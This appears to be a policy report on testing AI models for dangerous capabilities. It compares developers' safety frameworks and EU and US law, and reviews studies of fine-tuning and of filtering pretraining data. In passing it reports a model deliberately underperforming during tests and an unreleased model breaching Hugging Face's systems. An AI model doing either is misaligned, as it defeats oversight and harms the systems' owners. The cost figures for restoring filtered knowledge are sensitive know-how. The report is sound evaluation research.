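| Developmental reserve capacity | After training | After fine-tuning |

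The line between the second and third levels is clearer for models than for people, because an evaluator can check whether the weights changed. A long prompt can still blur the line by supplying knowledge that the model lacked.

In both people and AI models, too little support can hide a skill. Brehmer and colleagues retested their participants after eleven months, first without any reminder of the memory technique and then after renewed instruction. The older adults did better after the instruction. Similarly, a few worked examples can bring back answers that a tuned model seemed to have lost. Of all the methods used on people, testing with different levels of support seems the easiest to defend for AI, because researchers report several scores under stated conditions and do not try to divide one score among its causes.

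### Intelligence as efficient learning

A different approach is to measure how efficiently a system learns. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks. The measure takes account of priors (what the system starts with), experience (what it learns from) and generalisation difficulty (how far the test goes beyond both). ARC Prize explains that without such an adjustment, developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data. In simplified form, for a given level of skill, a task counts in proportion to

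generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two models reach the same skill on the same task. Model A starts with 900 units of relevant information and needs 100 more, while model B starts with 100 and needs 400 more. B is twice as efficient by this measure, because it used 500 units in total and A used 1,000. A fine-tuning experiment that counted only the practice examples would make A look more efficient, because A needed a quarter as much new information.

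Chollet's formula gives the same result whether pretraining counts as priors or experience, so it avoids the argument over where pretraining ends. But to use it, an evaluator would have to know how much of a model's pretraining was relevant to the task. In the full theory, that amount of information depends on the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no algorithm can calculate in general. The measure is therefore more useful for designing tests than for calculating a frontier model's score.

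Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one part of intelligence, since learning efficiency is one of 17 broad abilities in the most widely used model of human abilities. Their example is inspection time, how long a person needs to see two lines to tell which is longer. The task requires almost no knowledge or learning, yet people who are quicker at it tend to do better on complex mental tests, with a correlation of about 0.5. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), in an imaginary dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

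Measuring learning efficiency alone is not enough for safety decisions, because a model that needed an enormous amount of training to learn how to attack computer networks can do as much damage as one that learned quickly. Efficiency matters more for predicting what a model could soon learn to do.

### Achievement and intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai instead define intelligence as the greatest capacity to achieve new goals. Achievement is what someone has learned to do in a particular field through teaching or practice. On this view, an intelligence test is valid only if its problems are new to the person taking it. Developers had trained many AI systems on the same kinds of puzzles used to test them, so Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that the evidence pointed more to artificial achievement than to artificial intelligence. They suggested that even the general factor in language models'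 scores might be better described as "artificial general achievement".

Their warning about trained test-takers still holds, but their conclusion looks dated now that GPT-6.2 Astra has solved the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Training on other puzzle games may have helped, but it could not have taught the model the rules of games it had never seen.

The distinction is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Gignac and Szodorai use a vocabulary question to illustrate the objective scoring that an intelligence test needs, although people have to learn what words mean. Questions can also be more or less new, and nobody can say exactly how new one is to a model trained on a large part of the internet. By these definitions, base capability includes both the knowledge a model acquired in pretraining and its capacity to use that knowledge on new problems. A dangerous-capability test has to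 count both, since a recipe the model recalls from training can be as harmful as one it works out itself.

### Why tuning has no fixed share

Suppose an evaluator tests a base model in four conditions. The scores are invented.

| | Simple scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Without tuning | 10 | 15 |
| With tuning | 30 | 60 |

Adding the tuning first raises the score from 10 to 30, a gain of 20 points. Adding it after the better scaffold raises the score from 15 to 60, a gain of 45. The scaffold adds 5 points without the tuning and 30 with it.

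Averaging over both orders gives tuning (20 + 45) / 2, or 32.5 points, and the scaffold (5 + 30) / 2, or 17.5. These add up to the full gain of 50 points, which makes the split look more definite than it is. Without an interaction, the combined score would be 10 + 20 + 5, or 35. The actual score is 60, so the interaction adds 25 points. Averaging splits these equally between tuning and the scaffold, although neither produces any of them alone.

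The averages also depend on which ingredients the evaluator includes. Suppose pretraining counts as a third ingredient and the score is zero without it, whatever the tuning or scaffold. Averaging over all six orders gives pretraining about 31 of the 60 points, tuning 18 and the scaffold 11. Tuning's share falls from 32.5 to 18 even though no test result has changed.

In human studies, the credit for variance that practice and ability share also depends on the order, but for a different reason. Practice and ability are correlated in the people studied, and an experiment that assigned practice at random could remove the overlap. The 25 points would remain even in a perfect experiment, because tuning helps more with the better scaffold. An evaluator should report the four scores and the interaction, but not attribute a percentage to tuning.

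The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Tuning multiplies the odds of success by about 3.9 with the simple scaffold and by 8.5 with the better one. If the factor had stayed at 3.9, the combined score would have been about 40%, so on this scale the surplus is 20 points instead of 25.

### Generalizability theory

A single set of four scores could also reflect the particular tasks and scaffolds the evaluator chose. Psychologists developed generalizability theory to estimate how much such choices affect test scores and ratings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes it as a way to assess how far a score would hold under other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Each kind of condition, such as the task or scaffold, is a facet. A G-study estimates how much variance each facet and interaction adds, and a D-study uses those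 estimates to predict how reliable a different test design would be.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to agent leaderboards. For a ranking of models, their formula is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. MT is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, MS is the equivalent for particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. The number of tasks is t, and the number of scaffolds is s. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflected only persistent differences between models.

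Suppose M is 1, MT is 1, MS is 0.5 and E is 3.3. With 100 tasks in one scaffold, the reliability is 0.65. Using 1,000 tasks raises it only to 0.66, because more tasks don't reduce the error from using a single scaffold. Running the same 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds, which is still 100 attempts, gives 0.83.

Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from nine benchmarks. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds.

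A safety threshold applies to a model's absolute score, so a reliable ranking is not enough. If a new scaffold raises every model's score by 20 points, the ranking stays the same, but several models may cross the threshold. Generalizability theory has a separate error term for absolute scores that includes such shifts. Hardy and colleagues report that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

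The method also needs more models than many safety studies include. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied it to safety scores for five models in four scaffolds and on four benchmarks. The estimated reliability was 0.25, but the 95% interval of 0 to 0.88 is too wide to tell whether reliability is low or high. Neither study included tuning as a facet. Including it would require applying the same set of tuning recipes to several base models and running every resulting model in every scaffold.

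### A protocol for evaluators

The following protocol combines the methods that carry over best. The numbers are a reasonable minimum, not an established standard.

1. Write down the claim before testing. "This base model can do the task" and "a user could train this model to do the task" call for different results. Fix the tasks, the scoring, the score from guessing and the limits on tokens and attempts.
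2. Prepare about 50 unpublished test tasks, two separate collections of practice material, and a smaller set of transfer tasks with different content and format.
3. Obtain the base checkpoint, any mid-training checkpoints and the released model, with a description of the training data up to each one.
4. Test each checkpoint as it is, in at least two formats. Report its success on a single attempt and within 10 and 100 attempts, and check the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers.
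5. Make four copies each of the base and released models. Train two on each collection of practice material, changing the order of the data between them. Save each copy after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples to see whether the score is still rising.
6. Run the untrained models and the fully trained copies in three scaffolds, including a minimal one and one that suits the model. Give all of them the same limits, and repeat every run.
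7. Test the trained copies on the transfer tasks, and compare their gains there with their gains on the original tasks.
8. Report the score in every condition, the interaction between training and scaffold, and the variation between tasks, scaffolds, training runs and repeats. Confirm the highest score on fresh tasks.

Step 6 takes 3,000 attempts, because it runs ten versions of the model with three scaffolds on 50 tasks, twice each. Evaluators may be able to save money by choosing each task based on the model's results so far. In Bulut's data, 25 tasks chosen this way predicted the score on all 500 to within about 3 points on average. This method requires reliable estimates of each task's difficulty, which a new test won't have at first.

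An interaction is harder to measure than a single score. If each of four independent scores has a margin of error of 5 points, the interaction between them has a margin of 10. With 50 tasks the margins will often be larger, so an evaluator who needs a precise estimate of the interaction should plan for several hundred tasks.

Few outsiders could carry out every step, and the report should make clear which ones they had to leave out.

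| Access | What the evaluator can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the released model only | Effects of prompts, scaffolds and extra attempts | Effect of any training |
| Ability to fine-tune the released model | Also its score after standard preparation | What the developer's own post-training added |
| Base model, other checkpoints and data records | All of the steps above | What different pretraining would have produced |

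Using the invented scores from the example, an evaluator with full access could report the main finding this way: "The base model solved 10% of the tasks in the simple scaffold and 15% in the better one. After training on 10,000 practice examples, it solved 30% and 60%. The better scaffold therefore added 25 points more after training than before (the interaction), with a margin of error of 10 points."

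## Which version of a model do safety rules require developers to test?

Most safety rules direct developers to test the model they plan to release, usually with its refusals removed and a good scaffold added. The rules differ on whether testers must also fine-tune the model and on which later changes require a new test. Base models get little attention. Some of these rules are developers' own policies, and others are laws that partly rely on those policies.

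### Anthropic's policy before and after 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out the safeguards required at each dangerous-capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed stronger protection against misuse and theft of its weights.

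Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model could qualify through a fourfold increase in Effective Compute, which expresses a performance gain as the extra training computation that would have produced it. Doubling the computation and using it twice as efficiently would count as a fourfold increase. A model could also qualify after six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, even if its weights had not changed, because people might have learned to get more out of them.

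These two triggers come close to separating base capability from what people add to it later. Anthropic planned to track Effective Compute during pretraining, on material such as code and science. It used elapsed time to measure progress in tuning and elicitation because it had no better metric. Six months is a crude measure because a better scaffold can raise a score much sooner, as one did on ARC-AGI-3. Still, the time limit allowed for the possibility that a test result could go out of date while the model stayed the same.

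In a full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A method counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or much custom infrastructure. The assessment included a safety margin in case customers modified the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or thieves stole the weights and trained them further. Anthropic acknowledged that these future effects were very hard to estimate.

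Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They therefore tested versions without harmlessness training, since a model with that training may refuse tasks it can do. At a minimum, they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, expert prompts and further fine-tuning.

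This minimum did not include training on the dangerous task. A test that met only the minimum could have missed a skill that appears only after long training, as with the robot puzzles of Sun and colleagues. Testers also had to consider an attacker's fine-tuning, which partly addressed this problem, but they could do so with an estimate instead of an experiment.

If the evidence was inconclusive, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This rule is valuable because a weak test can miss a skill that the model has. But Anthropic judged the evidence itself, and its tests had not always been thorough. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations in the policy's first year left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its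 models was low. It extended the interval between assessments from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It replaces the old triggers with regular Risk Reports, which discuss the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards against them.

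| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic assesses risk | After a fourfold gain in Effective Compute or six months of better tuning and elicitation | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
| Fine-tuning in tests | Basic fine-tuning at least | No stated minimum |
| Models in development | Comparison during pretraining in some cases | Some internally deployed models |
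| If the evidence is inconclusive | Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed | Anthropic explains its judgement of the risk |

The new policy is stricter in some respects. Each Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, including old ones that would not have met either of the earlier triggers. If Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks of automated research or high-stakes misalignment than any model it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. When a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full report.

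Anthropic's rules on elicitation, however, have become less specific. According to its changelog, Anthropic once set the computation for elicitation at 1% of the total and specified a buffer below each threshold. In October 2024 it replaced both with a general duty to match the efforts of likely attackers. Version 3.4 of its policy requires evidence about capabilities but has no equivalent rule on how to elicit them.

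Anthropic dropped the figures because particular methods can become outdated as research advances. That is a fair objection to a fixed percentage, since 1% of a large training budget may be far too much for one test and too little for another, but it is a weaker reason for having no elicitation rule at all. A policy could leave the method open but require the developer to state which checkpoint it tested, how it fine-tuned it and how many attempts it allowed the model. Outsiders could then check whether two Risk Reports measured the same thing.

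### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish.

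OpenAI tests the version it plans to release, which it calls the deployment candidate. Testers try to approximate the full capability that the attacker in a given scenario could extract from it. They use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI adapts this preparation to the access attackers would have. For example, it might add fine-tuning if it releases the weights. A model may also underperform on purpose during a test, in which case the results would understate its capability.

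Matching the test to attackers' access is sensible, but it can leave a model with too little protection against theft. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could fine-tune them, even though OpenAI had never offered that access. OpenAI requires stronger security for a model that reaches High. But a model may score below High only because nobody fine-tuned it for the test, and OpenAI would then not require the security meant to keep thieves from fine-tuning it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy handled this better, because testers had to assume that theft was possible before they decided how much security a model needed.

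OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. Its procedure does not always reflect this. OpenAI first runs automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores indicate that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. If the model scores lower, an internal advisory group may decide that no further action is necessary. A low score can't justify that decision by itself, so the group also needs a good estimate of how far the score could rise with better elicitation.

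OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, describes a more cautious practice. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This resembles Anthropic's old default, although OpenAI offers it as an example of a safety margin, not a fixed rule.

The Preparedness Framework also requires a new assessment when a change in access means the old one no longer applies, such as when OpenAI enables fine-tuning or releases the weights. These changes affect what other people can do with the model, even though the model itself stays the same. An updated or distilled version needs a new assessment if its capabilities have increased significantly and unexpectedly.

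A footnote sets a weaker default for models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one below the High threshold. They ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This default is reasonable for a version that has a new tone or needs less memory, but risky for one trained on a hazardous subject or on long agentic tasks, because fine-tuning can make a model reliable at tasks it rarely completed before. The original model's score supports the default only if testers also know how much fine-tuning raises that score.

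According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra's Critical rating of September 2026 means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore rated the weights together with the tools that make them dangerous, which is the right approach because the threshold concerns what people could do with the model.

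The events before that rating show why a test just before release can come too late. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and began to introduce safeguards earlier in development, and stricter ones when it scales up post-training. The Preparedness Framework already allowed OpenAI to assess a checkpoint during development if it expected severe risks at that stage, but in August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

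Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has also moved away from fixed intervals. In its first version, of May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the third, of September 2025, it commits to assess a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions of that model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Evaluators try to equip the model with scaffolds like those users will probably build. The rule for later versions lets DeepMind skip trivial updates, but someone has to notice that performance has improved before the rule applies. If outsiders improve an old model's performance by building a new scaffold around it, there may be no new version to prompt an assessment.

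### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed legal guidance on elicitation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate such models and reduce the risks. They can sign the EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply.

Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches the relevant attackers' abilities and the model's expected use. The Code lists fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools, prompts and extra computation as suitable techniques, but does not require all of them in every test. However, a developer that sells fine-tuning to the public would struggle to defend a test without fine-tuning, because some attackers could buy the same service.

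Signatories also have to update their reports to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to think an earlier conclusion no longer holds, for example after further post-training or the addition of new tools. For their most capable models, they generally have to update them at least every six months. Anthropic used a similar combination of event-based and time-based triggers in 2025.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary of how it follows the Code. In it, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Better scaffolds and new fine-tuning access would be natural conditions to list, since either could let the model do more than an old score indicates.

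A different EU rule determines who is responsible after someone modifies a model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes another developer's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

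That is a very large amount of fine-tuning. A model with 200 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Another company would become the provider only after training it on almost 17 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens (a million examples of a thousand tokens each) would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/50,000 of the compute used to train the original model.

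The one-third rule is easy to calculate, and it protects small companies from duties they could hardly carry out. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning has changed what a model can do, since a short run on hazardous data can matter more than a long one on another language. Most of those who fine-tune the model will never have to run an equivalent test, so the original developer's test has to account for fine-tuning by others.

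California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also uses computation to decide which models it covers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the finished model is above the threshold even though the base model was below it. Counting these later stages closes a loophole, because developers now use a lot of computation for post-training.

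New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost of distillation exceeded $5 million. This would have included some small models trained using a much larger one. Later amendments moved the law closer to California's.

A law can count fine-tuning towards a limit without requiring developers to fine-tune a model when they test it. The Californian law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities and when a modified model needs new disclosures, but it does not prescribe any method of elicitation. A developer could run a light test and still comply if it described the test accurately and followed its own framework.

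The protection such a law provides therefore depends on how good the frameworks are. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They cover everything from risk identification to company governance, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a framework ignores later improvements. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

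### Should developers also test the base model?

Post-training can make a released model forget facts and miss solutions that its base model could find. Removing the released model's refusals does not necessarily reverse these losses. If attackers obtained the base model, they might therefore get more from it than tests of the released model would suggest.

Testing the base model also gives an earlier warning. Its weights exist before the developer finishes post-training, and thieves could take them at any time. In version 2.2, Anthropic planned for this only where an earlier model already required the stricter security standard. Anthropic would compare later models with that model during pretraining. If one became at least as capable, Anthropic would pause training until the stricter security was in place.

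Developers may build many products from one base model. An evaluator who knew how that model responded to several kinds of fine-tuning could also judge which new products needed a full assessment. That knowledge would support OpenAI's default for fine-tuned and distilled models better than the score of a single earlier version.

The public never gets access to the base model of a closed system. This common argument is a good reason to test the product first, but it does not cover theft or misuse by employees. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers across the industry make a convincing case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not cause a catastrophe. Those insiders might have access to base checkpoints as well as the finished model.

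Critics can also point out that a base model's score is hard to interpret. In METR's 2024 study, the base version of GPT-4 did much worse than the post-trained one, so an evaluator who tested only the unprepared base model would have badly underestimated what people could do with it. Testers therefore have to prepare the base model first, and the developer's own post-training is usually more thorough than anything an attacker could manage.

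That reply works well for general skills, such as following instructions and using tools, but less well for hazardous ones. Developers have good reasons not to train a product to design weapons, but an attacker would train it to do so. Either the finished product or the base model may then be the better starting point for fine-tuning, and only a comparison can show which.

A more practical objection to such a comparison is that biological and cybersecurity evaluations need scarce experts, so a second full set of tests could make the first one worse. Anthropic found that a three-month schedule led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Requiring developers to repeat every evaluation on every checkpoint would probably have the same effect.

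A short set of tests at the end of pretraining would avoid most of this cost. Developers could fine-tune the base model lightly, run automated tests in the most dangerous domains and compare the results with those of earlier base models. A large increase in scores would justify stricter security and a fuller test. The main assessment would still use the finished model with its refusals removed. If the developer intends to publish the base weights, the base model also needs a full assessment, because outsiders will have access to it.

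### Who can change the model

The right version to test depends on the threshold, because people differ in how much of a model they can change. Rule-writers can choose what to test based on each group's access to the model.

| Who has access | What they can change | What developers should test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Prompts, scaffold and number of attempts | The finished model without refusals, in the best available scaffold |
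| Customers with fine-tuning access | Also the weights, within the limits of the service | Also the finished model after fine-tuning through that service |
| Holders of open weights | Anything about the published model | Every published checkpoint after unrestricted fine-tuning |
| The developer | Any checkpoint, and how training continues | Checkpoints during development, and internal models with the tools they really use |

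Ordinary users can't remove a model's refusals directly, but some will find jailbreaks. Developers therefore need one test of what the model can do without refusals and another of how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks. If they test only the model with its safeguards on, a model with a dangerous skill and strong refusals gets the same low score as a model without the skill, and the difference appears only when someone gets past the refusals.

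When customers can fine-tune a model, the result depends on the developer's controls as well as the model. The developer may screen the training data, limit the number of examples or check the tuned model before the customer can use it. A fair test has to go through the same controls, and it should include harmless-looking data because an attacker would try to disguise their purpose. Allowing fine-tuning without any controls is much closer to handing over the weights. Anthropic noted in 2025 that if a developer releases weights, or lets untrusted people fine-tune without moderation, it may be difficult or impossible to show that the safeguards hold.

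Anyone with open weights can train the model for as long as they can afford and combine it with any tools. The developer can't take the weights back, so testers also have to allow for methods that don't exist yet. Someone who steals weights is in much the same position, but may have an unpublished checkpoint. Testers should state how much computation, training data and expert time they assume either kind of attacker has, because "unrestricted fine-tuning" could mean anything from a few hours' work to a second pretraining run.

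The developer has the most power to change the model, and its own use of the model can be dangerous even without a release. The developer can connect an unfinished model to its internal systems, give it more computation than any customer could buy, or use it to help train its successor. A test of the public product in a public scaffold would not cover these uses. For a threshold on automated AI research, the relevant version is the strongest internal model in the company's own scaffold.

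Access to a model can also change after a test, even if the model stays the same. A developer that starts selling fine-tuning moves some of its customers from the first row of the table to the second, and one that publishes its weights moves everyone with suitable hardware to the third. OpenAI already treats such changes as possible grounds for a new assessment. Regulators could extend this practice by having developers record, with each test result, which group's access it represents and which changes would invalidate it.

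## How much room should a danger threshold leave for later tuning?

A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold should add to its tested score a high estimate of how much later tuning could raise that score before the next assessment. These gains vary widely. OpenAI tuned one of its models for hacking and the score barely changed, but when the Chinese company Moonshot gave its model Kimi K3 more post-training, the model's score on a hacking test rose from 33% to 81% in about three months.

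### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could tune a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch.

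Researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general scores. For biology, they also trained it to search the web while reasoning and to work on tasks from the field. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The tuned version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

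OpenAI compared the tuned gpt-oss mainly with its closed model o3, which it had rated below its High threshold. The tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two scored about the same on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal advisory group concluded that the tuned model had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

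For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 solved anything in simulated computer networks without hints. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four points. The model had never refused these tasks, so refusals were not limiting its scores. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

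OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, which probably explains why more practice at hacking added so little. The study is good evidence that the methods of 2025 could do little to improve such a model. It is weaker evidence that better methods would also add little because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, their training sets were small, their scaffolds were basic, and they did not put back the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

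The study also compared the tuned gpt-oss with other companies' open models, without tuning those models or giving them the same tools. This made gpt-oss look stronger, so it doesn't undermine the study's conclusion that the release added little to what open models could already do. But the study doesn't show how dangerous the other models could become.

### Keeping knowledge out of pretraining

Developers can also remove dangerous material before pretraining, so that later tuning has less to bring out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of mid-training documents.

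The researchers then tested the models on biology related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The usual multiple-choice test measures this knowledge poorly, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran another version that hid the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects unrelated to biology did not fall.

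Next, the researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the suppression, but it did not give the filtered models the missing biology knowledge. Articles on other subjects could hardly have taught that biology, so the suppressed models must still have had the knowledge.

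Filtering has to be thorough to have this effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without those cuts. The two models differ in other ways, but the result suggests half the material was enough to learn from.

Even thorough filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

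### What it costs to put the knowledge back

A safeguard can withstand ten times as much training as the alternatives and still be easy to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the effort required in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study involving the UK's AI Security Institute. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of ordinary text. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data.

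The filter became more effective as the models grew. One test measured the correlation between a model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, this correlation rose by 0.196 for viral proteins in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by almost the same amount in both, 0.232 in the unfiltered models and 0.231 in the filtered ones.

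Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The table shows how much computation it took to recover the ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins, for a group of proteins on which performance recovered slowly. The shares of pretraining are calculated with the standard estimate of training computation.

| Parameters | Operations to recover | Share of pretraining | Approximate cost |
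|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ | 0.10–0.16% | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.33–0.37% | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 × 10¹⁸ | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |

These costs cover only computing time. An attacker also needs the missing data and enough skill to use it, though most of the relevant protein data is public. The results come from one family of models, trained once per condition. They measure predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

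Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost less than $100. They treat 10,000 training steps as about what recovery requires, while O'Brien and colleagues, who built the filter, present the same 10,000 steps as an attack that their models resisted. If the models had not fully recovered by then, the true cost is higher, but several times $100 would still deter hardly anyone.

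Tuning a frontier model would cost more. The 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance* were about 0.055% of the model's training data, and the largest protein model needed up to 0.42%. At the same price for computing, those shares of a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost between $180,000 and $1.4 million. Nobody has shown that the shares stay the same at that scale. If they do, filtering would stop most individuals who had the weights, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

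Fine-tuning on permitted data restores less capability than a comparison with an untuned model suggests. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model without fine-tuning. But when the unfiltered model received the same fine-tuning, it was still 0.091 ahead.

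Filtering therefore changes both the tested score and the headroom, by amounts that depend on who has access. Suppose a filtered model scores 30 on a hazardous test and an otherwise identical unfiltered model scores 50. If attackers can use the filtered model only through a service that doesn't offer fine-tuning, they may be unable to recover most of the 20 points, except through what they can supply in the prompt. If they have the weights and the missing data, they can probably recover all 20, so the developer should count those points as headroom. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have cited filtering to justify releasing weights. The protein results support that argument only where the missing data is hard to get.

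Skill may also become less of an obstacle. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that language models can help people remove the safeguards from open biological models, and that filtering slows or deters attackers instead of blocking them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the source of hacking skill

Moonshot published a rare comparison of a frontier-scale model with and without hazardous training data. The company removed material on cyberattacks from training before the open release, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

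The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but 47.7 points of the uncut version's 57.2-point improvement over K3 remained, or 83%. In log-odds, which account for the 100% ceiling on scores, 73% of the improvement remained.

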